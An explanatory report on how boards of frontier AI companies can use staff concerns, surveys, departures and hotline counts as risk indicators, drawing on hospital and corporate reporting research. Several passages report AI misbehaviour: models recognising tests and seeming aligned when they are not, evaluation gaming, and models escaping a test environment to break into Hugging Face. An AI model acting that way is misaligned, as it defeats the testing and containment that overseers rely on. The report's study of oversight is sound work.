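# Staff safety concerns, reporting channels and departures as risk indicators for AI company boards

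## What staff concerns can tell the board of an AI company

Company directors are accountable for risks they rarely see firsthand. They meet a few times a year and work from papers that management prepares, while the employees who build and test the product see its faults as they appear. Hospitals, banks and other industries have therefore tried to inform boards of what employees know by counting hotline reports, surveying staff about whether they feel able to object, looking at who resigns, and keeping written objections on file. The practice is newer and much less settled at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

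In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer thought it safe to release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of the employees Mills spoke to said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even to its own detriment.

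From that day, any director could read about these worries in the news. Nobody outside the two companies can say what information their boards had before then. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that AI companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves. Still, the press stories and open letters of 2026 give a fair idea of what there was for a director to see.

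### Why staff see risks first

Some of the risk comes from models that outsiders cannot use. In August 2026 Anthropic described one that it called Model 2. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Directors could read that description, as the public could, but the people who worked with Model 2 every day knew how it behaved outside formal tests.

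That knowledge has become more valuable because current models often recognise when they are being tested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Test results are much of what management can show a board, and a good result is weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it had spotted the test. In a warning quoted in Wright's *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam expected models to "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", where "aligned" means acting as the developer intends.

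Staff also know how carefully the company tested a model before release. In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A director looking at the release schedule before the escape would have seen nothing wrong. This case calls for some caution because reporters picked it for how it ended, and nobody has counted the worried emails after which nothing happened.

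Some safety findings are distorted before they reach the board. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study that the firm Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, some of them employees of leading AI companies. One person with direct knowledge of an unnamed company judged that it was gaming its safety evaluations. A developer that knows the questions in advance can do this by adjusting a model to pass, and a board that receives only the result cannot detect it.

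Directors depend on management for most of what they learn. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the directors believed they could not rely on their main source of information, and they had no established second source to check it against.

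Staff can still be wrong about the risks. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", but OpenAI had just fired them from that work, and people who see a risk early may still misjudge its size. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people already worried about AI, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), so a high level of worry there partly reflects recruitment. A director probably learns more from changes in how worried staff are than from the level of worry itself.

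### Four kinds of evidence

The most familiar evidence is a report made through a reporting channel, meaning any formal internal route for raising a concern, such as a hotline, a web form or a named officer. Staff concerns about security at OpenAI are the kind such a channel is meant to carry. Since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, staff had complained that outsiders could get at the company's technology too easily, and that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many unrelated projects. They raised this with top leaders and the board, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents charged one of its engineers with planting it. The company says it invests heavily in security and has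 restricted access to sensitive work.

The board did hear concerns from at least some people. But most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 left soon afterwards, and when a director leaves, the board can lose what employees told that director in person. A working reporting channel would have kept a log showing new directors how many people had complained about access to the code, over how many years, and what the company did each time.

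Survey answers are staff's replies, usually anonymous, to set questions about whether they notice problems, raise them and expect a fair response. A survey can measure how many staff think executives have lost touch with the risks. Two dozen sources cannot show how common that opinion is, when Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. The nearest thing to a public poll is a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, according to Korbak and colleagues. It supported "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safeguards can keep up. The signature count leaves out both colleagues who agreed but preferred not to sign and those who thought the petition was wrong. Surveys put the same question to everyone, and their results include the share who answered.

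Departures are resignations and dismissals, above all from the teams that work on safety. The best known of 2026 is Coxon's. He left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have vested two months later, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. His departure is weak evidence of any particular failing at Anthropic, because he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that competitive pressure would make it do so later. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon but did not resign. Counting departures would miss concerns like his.

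Recorded dissent is a written objection that the company keeps on file, answers, and makes visible to someone above the person who made the decision. The two OpenAI employees who emailed about monitoring came close to this, because they objected in writing and the executives answered. But nothing in the public account suggests that the exchange went to anyone above those executives. If a rule had sent it to a committee of directors, the committee would have known months before the break-in at Hugging Face that staff wanted closer monitoring and that management had put the release date first. The directors might still have backed management, but they would have made that choice knowingly.

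### From evidence to indicator

A key risk indicator is a measure reported to management or the board because a change in it may warn of rising risk. The term comes from risk management in older industries, and it has a narrower meaning in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which California's SB 53 now requires of large developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it in that context as a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. Each is paired with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold too, and a company that cannot manage this should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

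Evidence from staff is hard to translate into risk estimates or automatic responses. Suppose that 80% of a company's safety staff, the employees whose main work is assessing or reducing the risks of its models, agree in spring that they have enough time for testing, and that only 55% agree in autumn. No formula converts the fall into a probability of harm, and it would be odd to halt a model because of the fall alone, but it is a good reason for a director to ask what happened over the summer. A single grave report, however, needs an investigation at once, whatever the trend in the number of reports, and should not wait for the quarterly figures.

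Risk managers distinguish leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which record harm afterwards. In OpenAI's case, a rising number of staff objections to weak monitoring would have been a leading indicator, while the number of times a model escaped from its test environment was a lagging one. Lagging indicators are easier to trust, because an escape either happened or did not, whereas an objection may be mistaken, but they come too late to prevent the harm they record. Older industries improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies may not get the same chance, since some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. Departures are hard to classify because a resignation often comes at the end of a long dispute but may still come well before any accident.

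### Who reads the signals

The first reader should be the company's risk function, the staff who track risks across the whole business and do not answer to the people building the product. They can look into individual cases and notice when several complaints concern the same test or manager. The board sees a much shorter version, usually through one of its committees. This may be the audit committee, which in many companies already handles complaints about accounting and misconduct, or a separate safety committee. Some AI companies have another body above the board, and the two companies in the November story differ in how they arrange this.

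At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or his designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

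Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees, which appoints and can remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no shares and are independent of management and investors. It is less clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had found no explicit mandate giving the board that decision. The trust's main power is to appoint and remove directors, and to use it well the trustees need to know whether staff warnings are reaching the directors they chose.

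A committee can use its power to halt a release only if it learns of a reason to do so. At two banks, Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank, staff warnings existed for years but did not reach the board in a usable form. Judging by their written safety frameworks, AI companies have been poorly equipped to do better. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, the unit that checks whether a company follows its own rules. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may have had people doing the work without saying so in its framework.

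### Why some companies resist

Some companies do not accept disagreement as a risk signal at all, because experts with the same facts can differ in good faith over whether a model is safe enough. Among the people who spoke to Mills, some thought that researchers could still learn to control the most advanced models, and others wanted training to stop. If almost every release has a competent and sincere opponent on staff, even a well-run company will have a high count of objections. That count could also easily be used against the company. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its San Francisco headquarters. The protesters would have welcomed a leaked figure for internal objections, as would competitors and opposing lawyers. Managers can also use the count against their own staff by treating the team with the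 most objections as the problem. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody keep the count, but then the directors would not have it either, and the objectors could still talk to reporters.

Fear reduces the number of concerns that staff raise. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, while they say it punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). If the number of concerns raised inside OpenAI fell that autumn, the fall would be hard to interpret on either account. The inversion problem is that a board cannot tell from a low number of reports alone whether staff see few problems or see many and keep quiet.

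## Why a low number of reports can mean silence

Before a problem inside a company turns into a number in a board paper, somebody has to notice it, decide to raise it, and take it to the channel whose reports the company counts. The number that a board should expect is therefore a product:

*expected reports = problems noticed × chance that someone raises a noticed problem × chance that they use the counted channel*

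Suppose staff at one company notice 30 problems in a year and raise 10% of them, while staff at another notice 4 and raise 75%. If everyone who speaks up uses the hotline, each board receives 3 reports, but 27 problems went unreported at the first company and only one at the second.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the first company halves its problems to 15 while its staff become twice as willing to speak, the board still sees 3 reports, even though both safety and reporting have improved. If the 30 problems remain and staff start raising 75% of them, the board sees 22 or 23 reports, and a director who knows only that number may think the company has become much less safe.

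The formula leaves out problems that nobody has noticed. Those problems count as missed in the capture rate, which is the share of real problems that a reporting system records, so the capture rate is usually lower than the formula suggests.

### What keeps people quiet

The chance that someone raises a problem is often low. In *What happens when dissatisfied workers feel they can't speak up*, James Detert (2022), a management professor, describes an online survey of American workers that he has run since 2018. Respondents say they confront people above them about illegal, unethical or hurtful behaviour roughly a third of the time, and the rate is not much higher for ordinary operational problems. Detert also runs a simulation in a class that teaches people how to speak up. Each student pitches ideas to two actors playing executives, one of whom has instructions to make at least three belittling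 remarks to the other. About half the students never react. Fewer than a third of the students who noticed the first remark spoke up about it.

Fear of dismissal explains only part of why employees stay silent. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking business classes, and 34 of them had at least once kept an important concern from their bosses. Asked why, 30% mentioned a fear of labels such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on, 25% thought speaking up would be pointless, and 22.5% feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion. The sample is small and comes from one university, but the order matters to anyone designing a reporting channel. A firm rule against retaliation, meaning any harm a person suffers at work for raising a concern, may well prevent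 a dismissal, but it will do much less about colleagues who quietly stop sharing information.

Futility seems to keep at least as many people quiet as fear does. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because raising them seemed futile and 20% because they feared the consequences, according to an article quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015). In a 2024 survey by the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, 34% of employees who had kept quiet about misconduct doubted that anyone would act and 34% feared for their jobs. The results plausibly differ because reporting misconduct is riskier than suggesting an improvement. The reason for silence also affects the remedy, since an anonymous web form may help frightened employees but gives those who expect no answer no reason to use it.

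Both beliefs can spread through a workforce. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) uses the term for the widespread withholding of information about potential problems. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, describes how employees decide together whether it is safe to speak, often from second-hand information. For example, if someone objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that one caused the other, whether or not it did. Top managers, meanwhile, may take the silence for agreement. Employees are sometimes right to think that speaking up is dangerous. In November 2016, staff at the medical company MiMedx reported that it was inflating its sales figures, and the company denied it and sued two of the employees (Audit Analytics, *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, 2019). An internal investigation later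 found that the misconduct had happened.

When employees share a belief that speaking up is pointless, directors can't count on someone reporting a problem just because many people have seen it. If ten people notice a flaw and each independently has a 10% chance of raising it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 65%. If the ten have already agreed that raising it would be pointless, the chance may be close to zero. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

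Employees can also stay silent under good managers. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted at work. They found that reluctance often feels less like fear than like a sense that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*). People who hold such beliefs censor themselves even where they could safely speak. The number of reports may therefore take some time to rise under a new chief executive who welcomes criticism.

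### Who speaks anyway, and where they go

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined people who did come forward, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases covered 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside others, while financial motives played a part in 27% of cases. Fear of retaliation weighed against reporting in at least 43% of cases, doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%, and social costs in at least 47%. The true figures for these three deterrents could be as high as 77% to 83%, because the sources left the question open for many cases. The fear of retaliation was mostly justified, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered it.

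Everyone in this sample overcame those deterrents, so the study cannot show how many people they stopped. The cases are also famous ones, and an ordinary complaint to a hotline probably carries less risk. The most useful finding for a board may be that half of the whistleblowers took their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% took their last one there. None of those outside reports would have added to an internal count.

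Staff may also avoid a channel because they cannot tell whether their concern belongs in it. A hotline for reporting "violations" suits an employee who has seen a forged invoice better than a researcher who worries that tests of a new model were too short, which may break no rule. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes such a gap. It was published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies. AIWI found that OpenAI's 2024 policy left unclear what would trigger an independent investigation, and listed this among seven weaknesses likely to deter well-informed staff. OpenAI's revised policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, with examples such as unsafe model outputs. If the change works, the number of reports should rise even if the number of problems stays the same, so a director comparing one year with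 the next would need to know that the policy had changed.

A hotline can also be empty because staff get problems fixed informally, which is a healthy sign. An engineer who can get a flaw fixed the same afternoon by talking to the head of model testing has no reason to fill in a form. Where this happens often, the formal channel may receive almost nothing even though staff talk freely. Informal routes don't always work this well. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak monitoring, and the executives went ahead anyway. A hotline log would not contain either exchange. A company can correct for this by recording serious concerns wherever they arrive, though it should avoid turning every useful chat into paperwork.

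### The evidence from company hotlines

Compliance officers told the accounting professors Stubben and Welch that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports (*Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, 2018). The professors could test whether that goal was sensible because NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies, gave them more than 1.2 million anonymised records of internal reports by employees of American public companies. The records covered accounting, harassment and other personnel matters, business integrity, workplace safety, and theft or misuse of company property, but did not include names or the text of the reports. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, how much information each one contained, and how often managers opened and reviewed them.

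*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports two professors' main results from a sample of over 900 companies. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how much they used their internal whistleblowing systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in every six companies do.

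| Period after the reports | Pending material lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

More active companies did not have more reports to outside regulators either. According to Audit Analytics, the later version of the study covered nearly two million reports from 1,000 companies and found that the more active companies also had fewer government fines.

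Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that differences in willingness to report, and in how managers respond, matter more than differences in the number of problems. If companies differed mainly in how many problems they had, those with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. The effect is modest. A company that would otherwise have had 100 pending cases would have about 96 a year later, and chance alone can move one company's figure by more than that.

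The study does not prove that reporting prevents harm. The more active companies were also older and more profitable, and those whose rules protected managers from shareholders were less active. Researchers can adjust for profit and size, but it is much harder to adjust for a chief executive who takes complaints seriously. Such a chief executive would probably attract more reports and also avoid lawsuits in ways unrelated to the hotline. Lawsuits could also reduce reporting, if companies facing many of them discouraged staff from putting complaints in writing. The measure of activity also includes what managers did with the reports, so a company that only collects more of them should not expect the same result. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells hotlines and has republished the article on its website.

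These results don't transfer directly to frontier AI developers. Fox, who interviewed Welch, writes in *Report on Whistleblower Reporting* that the largest group of reports concerned human resources, and a dispute about a manager's conduct is quite unlike a dispute about whether a model is safe. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the harm that worries safety staff most, since a model could be dangerous for years before anyone had grounds to sue. But one finding does apply. Stubben and Welch found that fast-growing companies used their reporting systems less, and the leading AI companies have grown very fast, so a director at one of them should expect a low count even if staff are not afraid to report.

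### Asking staff what they did not report

The simplest way to detect silence is to ask staff about it anonymously. The seen-but-not-raised rate is the share of staff who noticed a problem and told nobody with power to act. If each company in the worked example had 100 employees and a different person noticed each problem, the rate would be 27% at the first company and 1% at the second, although both hotlines received 3 reports.

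In 2024, the Institute of Business Ethics found that 25% of employees had been aware of misconduct or illegal activity at work in the past year, and that 64% of those had spoken up. The other 36%, who had not, amount to about 9% of all employees. The true rate of silence is probably a little higher, because the survey defined speaking up broadly. Transparency International New Zealand's *Ethics at Work in Aotearoa* explains that the definition included telling management, telling another appropriate person or using "any other mechanism", and some of the people told may have had no power to act.

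In 2021, 18% of employees had been aware of misconduct and 57% of those had spoken up. About 10 in every 100 employees therefore spoke up in 2021, compared with 16 in 2024, a rise of more than half. A company that saw such a rise in its own reports could easily attribute it to a better culture. But willingness to speak up had grown by only about an eighth, while the share of employees aware of misconduct had grown by well over a third. The number who stayed silent also rose, from nearly 8 to 9 in every 100. A survey cannot show whether employees saw more misconduct because more occurred or because they had become better at recognising it.

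Survey answers are less reliable when employees don't trust the survey. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 24% of employees worldwide did not trust that a report of misconduct would stay confidential, and some of them will also doubt that a survey is anonymous. The measured seen-but-not-raised rate will therefore tend to be too low in a company where employees are afraid. The wording and timing of the questions can reduce this error but not remove it.

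### Comparing two lists of problems

A board can also estimate the number of problems without asking anyone whether they stayed silent. It can compare staff reports with a second list of problems compiled separately, such as the findings of audits or technical reviews. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some, return them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

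Suppose that reviewers find 20 problems in a year, staff report 12, and 4 problems appear on both lists. Staff reported 4 of the reviewers' 20 problems, so the estimated capture rate of staff reports is 20%. If staff were equally likely to report any other problem, their 12 reports are 20% of the total, and the total is 60. The general rule is to multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the overlap, so 20 × 12 ÷ 4 = 60. The lists together contain only 28 different problems, so about 32 are on neither list.

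Repeating the estimate over several years helps show whether a rise in reports comes from more problems or better reporting. If staff reports rise from 12 to 18 and the capture rate stays at 20%, the estimated number of problems rises from about 60 to about 90, and the company has got worse. If a new comparison puts the capture rate at 30%, there are still about 60 problems and the whole rise comes from better reporting.

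The estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent, meaning that a problem on one list is as likely as any other problem to be on the second. Often they are not. An obvious fault is easy for both staff and reviewers to see, and a reviewer may look into a problem because of a hotline report. Both make the overlap too large. With 8 problems in common instead of 4, the estimate would fall to 30 problems and the capture rate would seem to be 40%, making the board too optimistic. The opposite error arises when staff do not report problems they know the reviewers have already found. With only 2 problems in common, the estimate would be 120 and the capture rate 10%.

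In a company where people are afraid, the calculation is more likely to overstate the share of problems that staff report than to understate it. Staff may avoid reporting a problem that a powerful manager is responsible for, and internal reviewers, who work for the same company, may avoid writing it down. Such problems appear on neither list, so the calculation misses them. A board would do better to treat 20% as an upper limit on the capture rate than as its best guess, unless the reviewers came from outside and started work without seeing the staff reports. Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same problem, and with only 4 matches, a single decision changes the estimate a great deal. Three matches would give a total of 80 problems, and five would give 48. A common statistical correction for small samples puts the total nearer 54, with a plausible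 range from about 30 to 85. Even if the total were 30, staff reports would be catching fewer than half the problems.

### When more reports are bad news

A company that accepts this may make the opposite mistake of treating every rise in reports as a sign of trust. Stubben and Welch's result is an average over hundreds of companies, so a board cannot infer from it what happened in its own company last quarter. Reports also rise when things go wrong, and their content is then a better guide than their number.

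Safety reports at an AI company might rise from 3 to 9 in the quarter after staff are trained to use the reporting channel. If the 9 reports cover eight subjects, most of them minor, the training probably worked. If 5 of them come from three different teams and object to the same decision to shorten testing before a release, something has probably gone wrong with that decision, and it would be a mistake to credit the rise to the training alone. Rising severity is a similar warning, because better awareness of a channel usually brings in small complaints as well as large ones, while a real deterioration may bring mostly large ones. Another warning is a subject that recurs after managers have recorded it as fixed.

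None of these patterns is conclusive. Several teams naming the same decision is strong evidence only if each team saw the effects for itself, since people who share a chat group may be repeating one person's opinion. A rise in severity can also be a good sign for a while, because staff who have just lost their fear of speaking up may report serious problems they have kept to themselves for years. An investigator can often tell whether this explains the rise by asking when each problem began. Old problems suggest that staff have become more willing to report, while recent ones suggest that there are more problems.

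Stubben and Welch cite earlier research by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal, who found that companies with more external whistleblowing later faced more lawsuits and performed worse. The pattern for internal reports is the reverse. The finding fits the cases that Beri and Baker collected, in which people turned increasingly to outsiders as their cases went on. If internal reports fall in the same quarter that a regulator or journalist starts to hear from staff, the board has good reason to suspect that the problems remain and that staff no longer expect an answer from the company.

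## What hospital reporting systems show about counting reports

A company that counts hotline reports usually has nothing to check the count against. Hospitals can sometimes check theirs, because an outsider can read a patient's medical record long after the stay and judge whether the care caused harm.

### More errors on the better-led wards

In a 1996 paper, Amy Edmondson reported more medication errors in well-led hospital units, the opposite of what she had expected. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, says she chose eight units at random from two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts and visited the wards every day, and collected confidential written reports from staff. Edmondson counted the avoidable errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7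 per 1,000 patient days across the units.

She also surveyed the doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and 55% replied. The higher they rated their nurse manager's coaching, the more errors the investigators had found, with a correlation of 0.74 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Either units with better managers made more mistakes, or their staff were more willing to admit them. The pattern held when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which nobody has much reason to hide, were unrelated to how staff rated their unit. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the eight units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

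Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79 for errors found only through voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that the charts also revealed. This suggests that leadership affected what staff admitted more than what went wrong. With only eight units, however, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8 could have produced the 0.31. Edmondson accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors they disclosed. Her study provides good evidence that openness can greatly change an error count, but no evidence that the more open units were safer.

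In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson attributes the differences to small groups of four to 20 people and the particular doctors and nurse managers in charge, not to hospital-wide culture. Managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad". A company-wide count of reports can therefore combine a team that reports everything with one that reports nothing.

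### Reports and deaths at 148 English trusts

In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether a high count of incident reports is the mark of a good hospital, as Edmondson's result might suggest. They gathered 5.9 million reports filed between 2003 and 2013 by staff at 148 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). They expected trusts with lower death rates, more satisfied patients and less litigation to report more.

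Howell and colleagues compared each trust's reporting rate in 2011 with its other results. The median trust had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The correlation between the reporting rate and a mortality index, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was −0.01, so a regulator could not have used reporting rates to identify which trusts had more deaths than expected. The correlation between the reporting rate and patients' ratings of their care was 0.09. These results do not prove that reporting and safety are unrelated, because Howell and colleagues cite research that found the mortality index only weakly related to avoidable deaths.

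Reporting rates were weakly correlated with answers to the NHS staff survey. Trusts where more staff said that management encouraged reporting had higher rates (0.26), and trusts where more staff said that it punished people involved in incidents had lower ones (−0.18). Encouragement was associated with about 7% of the variation between trusts (0.26 squared). The correlation between reporting rates and the share of staff who said they had seen an incident in the past month was only 0.09, which could easily be chance. It should have been stronger if reporting rates mainly followed the number of incidents.

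Howell and colleagues' tables do not clearly support the claim in their abstract that trusts with more incident reports had significantly fewer legal claims per bed. That result would fit Stubben and Welch's finding about company hotlines. The correlation is −0.15, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 12% of the time, so it fails the 5% test that Howell and colleagues set. When they adjust for staffing and other factors, the 12% rises to 49%. The only significant link is in the opposite direction, with trusts that had more claims per bed reporting more incidents that harmed patients. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may write up an injury more carefully when they expect a claim. Alternatively, more injuries may lead to both more claims and more reports. An effect as modest as the one Stubben and Welch measured could go undetected among 148 trusts, so the hospital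 figures don't contradict their finding either.

Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, and the growth of the national reporting system is a good reason to agree. The system received 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005 and more than a million in 2013 alone, and nobody supposes that care got worse on that scale. Even the later totals probably covered a small part of the harm. Howell and colleagues cite a study published in 2007 that compared the system with patients' case notes and found that it had picked up only 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

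### How much harm the reports miss

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), a federal watchdog, has measured the capture rate of American hospitals twice, using national samples of Medicare patients taken ten years apart. Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) describes the method for the second sample, 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Nurses screened each record for "triggers", clues such as a note that the patient had fallen. Doctors then read the flagged records, along with those of every patient who returned to hospital within 30 days, and decided whether care had harmed the patient, how badly, and whether better care could have prevented it. A quarter of the patients had suffered harm, and the doctors judged 43% of the harm events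 preventable.

HHS OIG then asked the hospitals which of these patient harm events their own systems contained. They had missed 49%, according to its July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The equivalent figure in its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, was 86%.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
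| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Investigations or reports that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

Hospitals probably did improve, though by less than the headline suggests, since hospitals that missed half of the events did not necessarily capture the other half. The way they found events also changed. Nurses had reported 31 of the 40 events that hospitals captured in the first sample. In the second, hospitals most often found events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%), according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Much of the gain may therefore come from hospitals searching harder rather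 than from staff being more willing to report.

The newer figure is also old. It describes care in October 2018, but the hospitals answered the questions in 2023. By then, some may have failed to find an entry that once existed, which would make the share missed look too high.

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* (2025) lists the reasons hospitals gave for the gaps, and fear is almost absent from them. Staff had not thought of 46% of the missed events as harm, often because they were known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's illness, and in 16% of cases recording such events was not standard practice. Hospitals said their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events. However, these explanations came from the hospitals themselves, which are unlikely to say that their staff kept quiet out of fear.

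The 2012 findings show that reporting depends heavily on what staff believe they are supposed to report. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, which hospital safety campaigns often focus on, but only one of 17 events related to catheters, a common cause of harm. Administrators at 34 hospitals said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. The seriousness of an event made little difference. Hospitals had captured two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, and ten years later they were still no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

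In 2018 hospitals captured a much larger share of the harm than in 2008 but, as far as the figures can be compared, investigated a smaller share of what they captured. They told the inspector general's office that they had not investigated some events because they considered them unpreventable or had already dealt with the cause.

Legal requirements did not eliminate underreporting either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals reported five of the 15 captured events that federal or state rules required them to report to outside bodies. In one unreported case, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery and died. Some hospitals had misread the reporting criteria, and others could not say whether they had sent a report.

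### What England does with the numbers now

The NHS withdrew the system that Howell and colleagues studied on June 30, 2024, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January to March 2025)*. Its replacement, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, also accepts records of risks and of good care. NHS England, the body that runs the health service, tells users in its *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021) that the data reflect an organisation's recording culture and do not show whether the organisation is safe. It says users should write "recorded incidents", never just "incidents", and should not compare the totals directly with those from the old system. It also warns that careless presentation could discourage staff from recording anything.

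NHS staff recorded 804,069 incidents from January to March 2026. At acute trusts, which run general hospitals, the recorded rate ranged from 9 to 124 per 1,000 bed days. The actual rate is unlikely to vary 14-fold between trusts. NHS England says in *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) that a low rate may mean under-recording and a high one a more open culture. It also thinks that better recording probably explains why the total rises every year.

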